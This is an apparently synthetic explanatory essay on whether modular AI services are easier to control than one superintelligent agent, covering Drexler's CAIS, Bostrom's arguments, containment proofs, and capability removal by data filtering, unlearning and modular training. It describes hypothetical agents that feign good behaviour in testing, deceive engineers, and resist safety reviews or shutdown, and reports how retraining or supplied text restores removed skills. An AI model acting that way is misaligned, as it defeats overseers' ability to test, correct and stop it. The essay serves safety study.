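# Are modular AI services safer than a single superintelligent agent?

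## What are AI services, and what is a single superintelligent agent?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which a growing set of separate AI services, each doing a bounded task, can together do any task. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The report grew out of documents he had shared since December 2016, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers. He offered CAIS as an alternative to the single superintelligent agent usually pictured in writing about the dangers of advanced AI. Such an agent is one integrated system, far more capable than people in nearly every domain, that pursues its own long-term goals.

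The case that services are safer rests on two claims. The first is that operators (the people or organisations that run an AI system and decide what it may do) can withhold particular capabilities from the system. The second is that a set of services contains no unified adversary, meaning a single mind working to outwit the operators. Either claim could be true without the other. Services with no common purpose might still have every dangerous skill between them, and a hostile agent might lack a skill it needs.

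### The single agent

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to advance a goal. A chess program is an agent in a limited sense, because its goal concerns only the game. The superintelligent agent in the classic picture has a goal about the wider world and a long time to pursue it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built much of that picture from two theses. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) opens with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill doesn't determine what the ends are, so a brilliant machine could conceivably have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis implies that a machine would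 not necessarily come to share human values just by becoming clever enough, but it leaves open how likely any particular goal is.

The other thesis, instrumental convergence, makes such agents partly predictable. Some intermediate aims, called instrumental subgoals, help with nearly every final goal, so many different agents would adopt them. Survival is the standard example. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists to act on it, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal, because it would then work toward something else. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks preserving the goal is more fundamental than survival. Omohundro (2008) had already argued for similar tendencies and added the acquisition and efficient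 use of resources. He called them drives, a word Bostrom finds misleading because most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom's claim covers many agents and situations, with exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goal so that others could trust its promises. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's wording suggests that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable, but philosophers have also defended accounts based on fit, and a defender of the thesis has to say which account it relies on. The premise about time matters most for the comparison with services, because the survival argument starts from a goal that extends into the future and applies much less to a system whose goal is complete when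 its current job is.

The remaining element is self-improvement. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help the machine find the next, and it would soon far exceed human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. In the single-agent version, the system improves itself, so the results of a safety test it passed might no longer apply a month later.

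### Why such an agent is hard to control

Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that an agent can behave well in testing and still be dangerous after release. In his example, AI systems come to run cars, trains and military drones. The early ones cause accidents and the smarter ones cause fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then develops a general system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The system becomes more cooperative as its intelligence grows, so the group lets it out. The earlier lesson does not hold here, because an agent with goals its makers would reject needs to cooperate only while it is weak enough for them to shut down. Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an agent behaves well until people can no longer stop it and then acts on its own goals.

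The agent could form this plan later. Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can only do that by giving useful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably, it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. An agent could also deceive people without caring about its own survival. It might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examine the failure put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

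This is a thought experiment, and it gives no probability that a real system would behave this way. The scenario requires an agent that has goals beyond the test, can tell that it is still too weak to resist, and can keep up the appearance of good behaviour. If those conditions hold, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence that an agent is trustworthy, because a treacherous agent would also behave well.

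Even if the agent hid nothing, its individual actions would also be hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, illustrates this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a stronger player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky would guess the same move for either player, the one that looked best to him. His belief is about the outcome of the game, which he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict the destination but not the turns.

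Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why a stronger player's moves have to be unpredictable. Anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. The entry then imagines a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move the observer missed. A list of forbidden actions would therefore protect the operators of a hostile superintelligent agent only against the actions they thought of.

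This falls well short of total ignorance. If a domain is simple and closed enough that people already know the best play, as in noughts and crosses, no intelligence can surprise them in it. Unpredictable steps toward a predictable end are also not alarming in themselves. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that one can forecast a room's temperature without knowing when the thermostat will switch on the heating. The chess case is comfortable because everyone knows Kasparov wants to win. When an agent's final goal is uncertain, the outcome is hard to foresee too, and the agent's instrumental subgoals may be the only things one can predict with any confidence.

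### The computability argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the stronger claim that containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. The argument attracted much press attention after the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published Alfonseca and colleagues (2021).

It starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people, and FALSE if it would not. Take an arbitrary program T with input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then, once T has stopped, calls a routine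 that harms people. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops, so:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, no such checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise, which requires the checker that cannot exist. They show how hard even tiny programs are to analyze by citing a Turing machine (a minimal formal model of a computer) with five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

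The proof in "Superintelligence cannot be contained" is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns a procedure that works on every program, while engineers need to know about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers can also write software that is easy to check, and could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

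Alfonseca and colleagues had considered a similar reply. They argue that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under those restrictions. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful superintelligence needs unrestricted generality, which no theorem settles. Their definition of containment is also demanding. An operator who refuses to run anything he cannot verify will be safe, but he will not meet the definition because he will also block many harmless programs, and he will lose usefulness as a result. CSER concedes that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice and can have unintended consequences.

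The theorem's proof applies to programs whether or not they have goals, so it gives no reason to favour services over agents as such. At most, it favours designs restricted enough to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw that conclusion from a similar proof in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They argue that the architecture should guarantee alignment from the start, and that the guarantee should include a constraint forcing the system to stop after a finite number of steps. A service has a limit on running time by definition, but a program can still do harm before it stops.

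### Services

A service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition comes from a summary of Drexler's report that Sotala (2020) used in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. To build a service, developers pick a problem, define a space of possible solutions, state an objective and use an optimisation method to find a system that performs the task. LessWrong, a related discussion site, contrasts such a system with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

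Drexler's example of an AI service is translation. The task is episodic, which means that each job has a beginning and an end, and the next job does not continue it. The example defines a service by its bounded task, so the system that performs it may still have superhuman knowledge. Drexler expects that training on an enormous range of text would improve the system, as would deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering, because translating a geophysics paper well takes some understanding of geophysics. He claims that if developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, it will use all of this knowledge for translating, since computation spent on anything else would be waste. Whether training really produces a system this narrowly focused is an empirical question.

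Drexler treats agents as one class of product that can provide services, and he regards the planning and perception inside a self-driving car as services to the rest of the vehicle. His model does without agents that have open-ended goals of their own, and especially agents that rebuild themselves.

Drexler (2019) argues in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, that a collection of specialized AI services can match an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the collection is comprehensive, the "C" in CAIS. Research and development consists of tasks, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, testing it and watching it in use. If AI can come to do all human tasks, it can come to do these, and the services then include one that develops new services. A client who needs something that no existing service provides can have one made.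 Because the collection can expand in this way, it can be general as a whole even if no single service is.

Good's feedback loop still occurs in this model, but across a development process that people can inspect and divide up. Better AI tools speed up AI research, which yields better tools. In Drexler's version, stable systems build other stable systems, and a translation system never needs the machinery for building translation systems. He expected fundamental advances to depend on human insight for some time. The slides describe the model as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, so evidence that AI is developing differently counts against the forecast but doesn't refute the advice.

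### One research programme, two designs

Suppose that an institute wants a new drug for pancreatic cancer. Under the services design it divides the work into six parts.

| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | A question and a body of papers | A ranked summary of findings |
| Target selection | The findings and patient data | A short list of proteins to attack |
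| Molecule design | One target protein | Candidate molecules |
| Synthesis planning | One molecule | A recipe for making it |
| Laboratory control | A recipe and a set of assays | Measurements |
| Trial planning | The results for the best candidates | A draft protocol for tests in patients |

Drexler notes that specialised services can combine to provide complex ones, and that some services coordinate the others. A coordinating service, or orchestrator, divides a large task, assigns the parts to other services and combines their results. In this example, it would send the chosen protein to the molecule-design service, collect the candidates and request recipes for the best of them. The institute's staff can inspect the material at every hand-off. The molecule-design service's job ends when it returns its candidates, and on Drexler's account it has no goal concerning what happens to them afterwards.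 Drexler expects these features to make services easier to control.

Under the other design, the institute gives one agent the goal of finding a drug that lengthens patients' lives, along with a budget, the laboratory and several years. The agent reads the papers, chooses a protein to target, designs and makes the molecules, and changes course when results disappoint. It may well work faster because there are no hand-offs, but the staff see only what it reports or what they think to look for. Bostrom's argument also applies to it directly. More laboratory time and a larger budget would help it reach its goal. If the staff propose to switch it off in the third year for a safety review, the delay would set back that goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent the review even if it bears no one ill will. Its cooperation over the previous two years would tell them little about how it would respond.

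### Where the systems of late 2026 fall

The leading systems of October 2026 match neither design. Developers train general models, each a single network that can summarise papers, write code, propose molecules and draft a trial protocol. Operators often run many copies of such a model under an orchestrator, which may be another copy with different instructions. An institute that built its cancer programme this way could keep all six boxes in the table but use the same model in each.

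Copies of a general model that do different jobs in a research programme are, judged by function, a set of services. Drexler defines services by what they do and deliberately leaves open how engineers build them, so a model that receives one protein and returns a list of molecules is providing a molecule-design service. But the copy that reviews the literature also knows how to plan a synthesis, because all the copies have the same skills and differ in the instructions, tools and permissions they get. Withholding a capability from one part of the programme is therefore a different engineering problem than it would be with separately trained specialists.

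It is also unclear how many agents such a system contains. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that software able to copy itself and swap memories might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. For some purposes, he suggested counting agents by their final goals instead of their bodies. By that measure, a thousand copies count as a thousand small agents if each wants only to finish its current task, but as one large agent if they share a long-term goal, even if the institute's chart shows them as separate components.

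## Why might services be easier to control?

Drexler argued for services in two reports and several later essays. Laid out in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Separate components can together provide broad capability.
2. An operator can leave out a component or refuse to run it.
3. The other components cannot restore what is missing.
4. No component has both the motive and the means to defeat the operator.
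5. The components will not join forces against the operator.

The argument needs Premise 1 because an AI no more capable than a calculator is easy to make safe. The services have to be able to do what the single agent could do. Drexler points out that no one task needs every skill, and that a component which learns a skill in depth can serve many tasks. A car that learned only from roads might know little about children who chase balls, because that is rare on roads and common on playgrounds. It would do better with help from a component that has a wider model of how people behave. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler adds that human organisations already have superhuman abilities and consist of many specialised parts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) with seeing, before ChatGPT, that the first truly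 powerful AI would be a group of interacting services and not one inscrutable agent. That supports the premise as a forecast, though it doesn't show that services can match a unified system at every task.

Premises 2 and 3 belong together. If laboratory control has its own program and interface, the operator can withhold it by not running the program. A single network that plans, talks and runs the laboratory has no separate program to leave out. But withholding a component achieves little if the rest can make up for it, and CAIS includes a service that builds new services on request. An operator who withholds a skill must therefore also stop that service from rebuilding it. Drexler accepts that a fully comprehensive collection could provide dangerous services, including one that builds agents with goals people would reject.

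Premise 4 allows a component to have the motive or the means, but not both. Drexler expects most services, like his translation system, to lack the motive, because he thinks bounded tasks do not lead to instrumental subgoals. Premise 5 covers the remaining case, in which one component has the motive and others supply the means. He argues that such collusion is fragile when the components differ and can exchange little information.

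### Two independent halves

Premises 2 and 3 support the claim that operators can withhold capabilities, and premises 4 and 5 support the claim that there is no unified adversary. Suppose the institute with the pancreatic cancer programme is worried about lethal compounds. It could withhold synthesis planning and laboratory control from its AI and have its chemists do that work. Separately, it could choose between one agent and a set of services.

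| | One unified agent | Services with no common goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The institute withholds synthesis and laboratory control** | The agent may resist a safety review, but it cannot make a compound. It would have to persuade or deceive a chemist. | The molecule-design service returns its candidates and the chemists decide what to make. The main dangers are mistakes and misuse by staff. |
| **The institute withholds nothing** | The agent can design, make and test compounds, and it has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it. | The services could make a poison between them, but none has a reason to. A person in charge of the orchestrator could order one. |

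The classic danger is an agent with full control of a laboratory. Drexler quotes a draft by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research is not one task. It includes modelling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients, and the law already requires human oversight of much of it. He found it hard to imagine developers training one generic system for all of this. General models can now do several of these jobs, so his reply depends more on how institutes assign the work than on what a single model can learn.

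Withholding resources such as a laboratory limits even a unified agent, which cannot make a compound just by wanting it. Having separate services helps even when the institute withholds nothing, because staff could send a proposed molecule to a toxicology service that gains nothing by approving it. A single agent would be reviewing its own proposal. Drexler considers an outsider's ability to consult an agent's competitor a basic reason not to treat a set of agents as one.

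The two halves are logically independent, but the failure of one may make the failure of the other more likely. On Drexler's account, a service has no reason to look for a skill it lacks, but a unified agent does. Suppose, for illustration, that a unified adversary arises in one programme in ten and that withholding fails in one in ten. If the failures were unrelated, both would occur in one programme in a hundred. If an adversary could get around the withholding half the time, both would occur in one in twenty. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) lists as an open question which control measures are independent, so that their probabilities of failure multiply, and which share a way of failing.

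A malicious person who takes over the orchestrator can use obedient services to cause harm, even if the services have no harmful goals of their own. Withholding capabilities protects against that person, but the absence of a unified adversary among the services does not. Whether the institute should prefer a limited agent or an unlimited set of services therefore depends partly on whether it worries more about its AI systems pursuing harmful goals or its staff misusing them.

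### Distillation

In a 2015 report, Drexler considers a hard case in which an AI can improve AI systems without any obvious limit and nobody can read its contents. Commercial and other pressures ensure that people will use it, although nobody has solved the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. He asks how people could use such a system at low risk until that problem is solved.

His answer begins by having the AI produce a much smaller one. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest specification of a system that still does its job. He writes the step as an operation:

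Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI

The first entry does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites, and the metric scores the results. The winner is the smallest candidate that performs well on a wide range of tests after studying suitable course material. Since the course supplies the facts, a candidate that also stores them is larger than it needs to be. The winner should therefore be able to learn but contain little content beyond something like mathematics and logic.

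Infants show that this separation is possible, because they can learn any language but start with no vocabulary. A distilled system could not guess the vocabulary either, since it could not deduce from logic whether to expect Chinese, English or Klingon. Distillation would also remove most knowledge of biology, along with any chemistry that depends on physical constants such as the electron's mass. Drexler expects it to remove plans for action in the outside world too, because a specific plan contains many facts about that world.

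A hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery it needed for learning. Drexler replies that distillation could build new, compact machinery for the same function, and that nobody would need to understand the old version to discard it. But in his proposal the suspect AI does the distillation itself. His defence is to start earlier, using the copies of a system that developers routinely save as they work. He assumes that the ability to improve AI arrives before dangerous agency does, or that developers can return to a harmless saved copy and make it arrive first. If this assumption is wrong, the operator is relying on a hostile system to remove its own hidden plan, and distillation offers little protection.

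### The points of control

Distillation limits a model's size, and so how much information it can contain. Once the learner contains little information, the operator can also decide what it studies, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A system could become superhuman at the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft without studying language or politics. Auditors would check the course material because they can't read the network itself. However, a system might infer things it wasn't taught. Drexler thinks the limits of inference are clear in some fields, but that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could work out from samples of informal knowledge about the world. Metering also can't remove knowledge that the job requires. Many cancer drugs work by killing cells, so a molecule-design service has to learn a good deal about toxicity.

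Jobs bring information with them as well. A molecule-design service that remembered ten thousand requests might piece together how the institute's staff check results and what they tend to miss. Drexler proposes saving the system's state once and starting every job from that copy, which he calls checkpoint/restart. This also makes the system's behaviour more consistent, which helps engineers find faults, but it prevents the system from learning from experience. In his sketch of an engineering system, a curator component makes up for this by storing good designs in a shared catalogue, which serves as the system's memory and which staff can inspect. The designs are stored in a compact standard form that reduces how much information they carry.

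The operator trains specialists by giving copies of the same learner different courses. A second round of distillation can then remove whatever a specialist does not need, including its ability to learn. In the 2019 report, Drexler claims that systems will reliably lack skills far from their tasks, such as theorem proving in a vision system. Developers have since found it easier to adapt a general language model to each role. In his update of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler welcomes this because generality makes specialisation easier, with better performance and lower costs. This supports premise 1 but weakens the control, because an adapted model may keep its other skills unless experiments on removing capabilities show how to remove them.

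A narrow specialist is of limited use alone, so the operator has to combine several and can use the arrangement to control them. In Drexler's engineering system, one component chats and sketches with the user, and another turns the conversation into a formal physical specification. Design generators propose solutions, evaluators test them in simulation, and an explainer translates the results for the user. No component both designs and talks to people, and a system would need both abilities to invent something harmful and persuade someone to build it. Drexler later divided whole projects in a similar way. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people.

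The remaining control is to separate development from use. A released service can be a fixed piece of software, so testers examine the same version that users will run, and their results stay valid for longer than if the service kept changing. To improve it, developers pool the experience of many copies, train a new version and test it before release. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which improve through data from the whole fleet and would be uncompetitive if each car learned only from its own trips. However, a fixed program can still behave badly in situations the tests didn't cover.

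Drexler's 2019 list also includes pressure for efficiency, which he expects to keep a translation system on its task. This argument depends on the same claim about bounded tasks as premise 4, so it adds little for anyone who doubts that claim.

### What the channels reveal

Drexler thinks it would be unwise to assume that people will be able to read the inner workings of future AI systems. He argues that an operator can still set an upper limit on what each component knows. Information that never entered a component, in training or in use, is not in it. A component also cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever private code it uses. For a component *i*, the limit is:

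K(i) ⊆ Infer(T(i) ∪ M(i))

Here K(i) is everything the component could know, T(i) is its training material and M(i) is the set of messages that reach it. "Infer" adds whatever a capable system could work out from T(i) and M(i) together. The senders are limited in the same way, so the operator can trace back through the whole network what could have reached a component.

For example, the institute wants to keep the patient data held by the cancer programme's target-selection service from reaching the molecule-design service. Patient details could pass between the two services if they communicate in free text. Restricting each message to a choice from an approved list of 500 proteins limits it to at most log₂ 500, or about 9, bits of information, far less than a patient's record requires. Restarting the molecule-design service from a saved copy after each job prevents it from assembling a record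 out of many messages.

The limit is much weaker for a general model. If it was trained on a large part of the internet, it could infer a great deal about almost any public subject, even with narrow channels. Narrow channels can still keep private information from it, such as the schedule of safety tests or the laboratory's passwords.

Channels can also show what a component is doing. Drexler expects a component trained with access to a good outside tool to use that tool rather than develop the same skill internally, provided the training rewards efficiency. Each use of the skill then appears as a request. A system that organises food production would normally request help with preparation and delivery, so a request for help synthesising a neurotoxin to put in food could trigger a warning.

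Plans become visible in the same way. *The Open Agency Model*, a later post about Drexler's proposal, points out that a single agent's plan may stay hidden inside it. Separate components have to pass a plan along in a form that the next component can act on, and people may also be able to read it. A reply on the same page objects that overseers should examine the activity inside the network as well as the written plan. The objection seems right, because a readable list of steps can leave out a step's purpose.

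### What Drexler concedes

Drexler's 2015 report says that these controls "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with superintelligent and effectively unconstrained abilities. Drexler adds that finding means to an end is a matter of degree, with circuit design and strategic planning on the same continuum. This directly undermines premise 3, since the operator may approve every component without knowing what the components can do together.

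Drexler concedes in the 2019 report that the features of CAIS "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling an AGI agent. He thinks that services would make such an agent easier to build, and that someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He also sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A service that books laboratory time for one afternoon has a clearly bounded task. If the institute extends that task to a month, and then to the whole programme, the service comes to resemble an agent with a long-term interest in keeping the laboratory, though no single extension makes it one. An operator therefore can't establish premise 4 by calling a component a service.

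Some of the risks he lists would remain even if every component did its job. Malicious people could use services to do harm, and ordinary businesses could use them in ways that threaten jobs or privacy. Services could please the people they harm, as addictive games already do. Linked services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, a risk he thinks needs further study. He expects particular difficulty from people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible.

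Drexler has since made this concession more strongly. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that his model anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably." He hopes that people will already have powerful services by then and can use them for advice, monitoring and defence. That requires the services to arrive some time before the first dangerous agent, but a collection of services that can build almost anything on request could make that time short.

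## Can a capability be withheld from an AI system?

Premise 2 is that an operator can leave out a component or refuse to run it. This is easy when each service has its own program. When the services are copies of one general model, withholding a skill from one copy requires changing either that copy's network or the software around it.

There are three ways to withhold a capability from an AI system. Developers can keep the model from learning it by leaving the relevant text out of the training data, or they can try to remove it after training. Alternatively, the operator can leave the capability in the model and deny it the tools, information or permission to use it.

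Changing the network is hard because of how language models learn. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Text about viruses and text about gardening adjust the same parameters, so no part of the finished network holds only virology.

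### Keeping the skill out

In data filtering, developers choose a subject the model should not learn, use a program to find material on it in the training text, and train the model on the rest. The model could still gain the knowledge if the filter misses some documents, if someone later trains it on the subject or includes the facts in its input, or if it works out the facts itself.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first two of these in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them removed biology relevant to biological weapons from the data. Their filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed on that check alone. The stricter version discarded the rest. A gentler version, used only in the last stage of training, sent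 the suspect documents to a second program that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format that doesn't show the model the choices side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no visible loss on unrelated subjects.

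The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

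O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect getting good training material to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The models were also weak by design, because training stopped once the unfiltered version scored 50% on the standard questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a much stronger model would respond to the same filter.

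Supplying the missing information in the prompt restored the capability much better than retraining did. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Circuit breaking impaired the models' use of the passage, but no defence or combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, lists the same weakness: a model trained without a capability may acquire it through an online search tool.

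If a search tool can find the dangerous facts, a person could usually find them without the model, so the model may add little. But this is less reassuring for a set of services, because another component could do the searching.

### Bigger models and imperfect filters

A filter that works on small models might fail on larger ones, which learn more from each example. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens because a harmless document may contain a sentence or two on the unwanted subject. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

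The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored about as well as chance on two medical examinations, and one filtered model generated the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Developers could still train the token-filtered models to decline medical questions, although recognising a subject might seem to require some knowledge of it.

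These results are encouraging for premise 2, but they don't settle whether filtering will keep working as models get larger. Rathi and Radford also retrained their filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered ones. Relative to the compute used in pretraining, larger models needed less retraining to catch up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn from fewer examples, will need increasingly extensive filtering.

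### Removing the skill after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and repeating pretraining for a large model is very expensive. Unlearning starts from a finished model. Developers collect text on the unwanted subject and text on everything else, then adjust the parameters so that performance falls on one and holds steady on the other. The standard example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers a layer produces as it reads a token. RMU minimises

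‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here *x* is a token of unwanted text, *y* a token of ordinary text, and h the hidden state. RMU pushes the hidden state for unwanted text toward *u*, a fixed random direction unrelated to the subject, and *c* sets how far. The model ends up processing that text as something like noise. The other term keeps the hidden state for ordinary text close to h₀, its value before unlearning, and α sets that term's weight.

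Removing knowledge from a trained model lowers its test scores, but the parameters that held the knowledge are still there and may need only a small correction to restore it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU, an unlearning method, to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Retraining on 13 million tokens of biology returned the model to its ordinary level, while models that had never learned from the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach it.

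Ordinary use can also undo unlearning. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied nine unlearning methods to three open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published. One crude method, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, reduced Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio to exactly chance. It also cut the model's score on a broad test of academic subjects from 82% to 28% and its score on school mathematics to zero. RMU was far gentler and lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score from 83% to 44%. After 250 million tokens of standard instruction training with the life sciences removed, that score rose back to 78%.

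Recent surveys are cautious about unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes a model that no longer gives the answer, a model whose knowledge is weaker, and a model that has truly forgotten. Most gradient-based methods achieve only the first, and true forgetting remains an open problem. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers current solutions immature, with trade-offs between practicality, completeness and robustness. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing knowledge more strongly does not necessarily remove it more completely, and that removing knowledge jointly from several independent agents is still an unsolved problem. An operator who relies on unlearning should therefore assume that anyone who can retrain the model can recover the skill.

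### Building parts that come out

Removal would be easier if the unwanted skill sat in one place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, showed that developers can arrange this during training by controlling which text adjusts which parameters. Shilov and colleagues refined the idea into selective gradient masking. For a model that should be able to lose its biology, the steps are:

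1. Reserve a small share of the network for biology.
2. When the model trains on text clearly about biology, compute the gradient as usual but set it to zero everywhere outside the reserved share. Only the reserved parameters change.
3. When the model trains on text clearly about something else, switch the reserved share off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. When the subject is uncertain, train the whole network normally.
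5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method improves on filtering in step 4. When a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. Under gradient masking, the reserved parameters already handle biology by the time the model sees most of the missed articles, so training on them mostly adjusts those parameters. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It matters because good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

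In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to relearn biology, seven times as many as a model treated with RMU. A strictly filtered model needed as much retraining as the masked one, but the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science from the training data. Masking preserved more general knowledge for the same loss of biology knowledge, though it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

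Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built several removable parts into one model. Each layer has a core that always runs and some small modules, one for each sensitive subject:

output = core(input) + m₂·module₂(input) + … + m_N·module_N(input)

Each *m* is 1 or 0, and the operator sets it when the model runs. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching these four modules on or off gives 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each. The institute could switch virology on for its target-selection service and off for the copy that plans trials.

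Roland and colleagues scored removal by how far through training an ordinary model predicts a subject equally well. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0.6 means the level an ordinary model reaches 60% of the way through. When only half of the training text had labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering. The modular approach clearly worked better, but the model was still far from ignorant of those subjects. Much of what a small model learns about predicting virology papers is how to predict English, and removing a module doesn't take that away. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss on removed subjects grew with model size.

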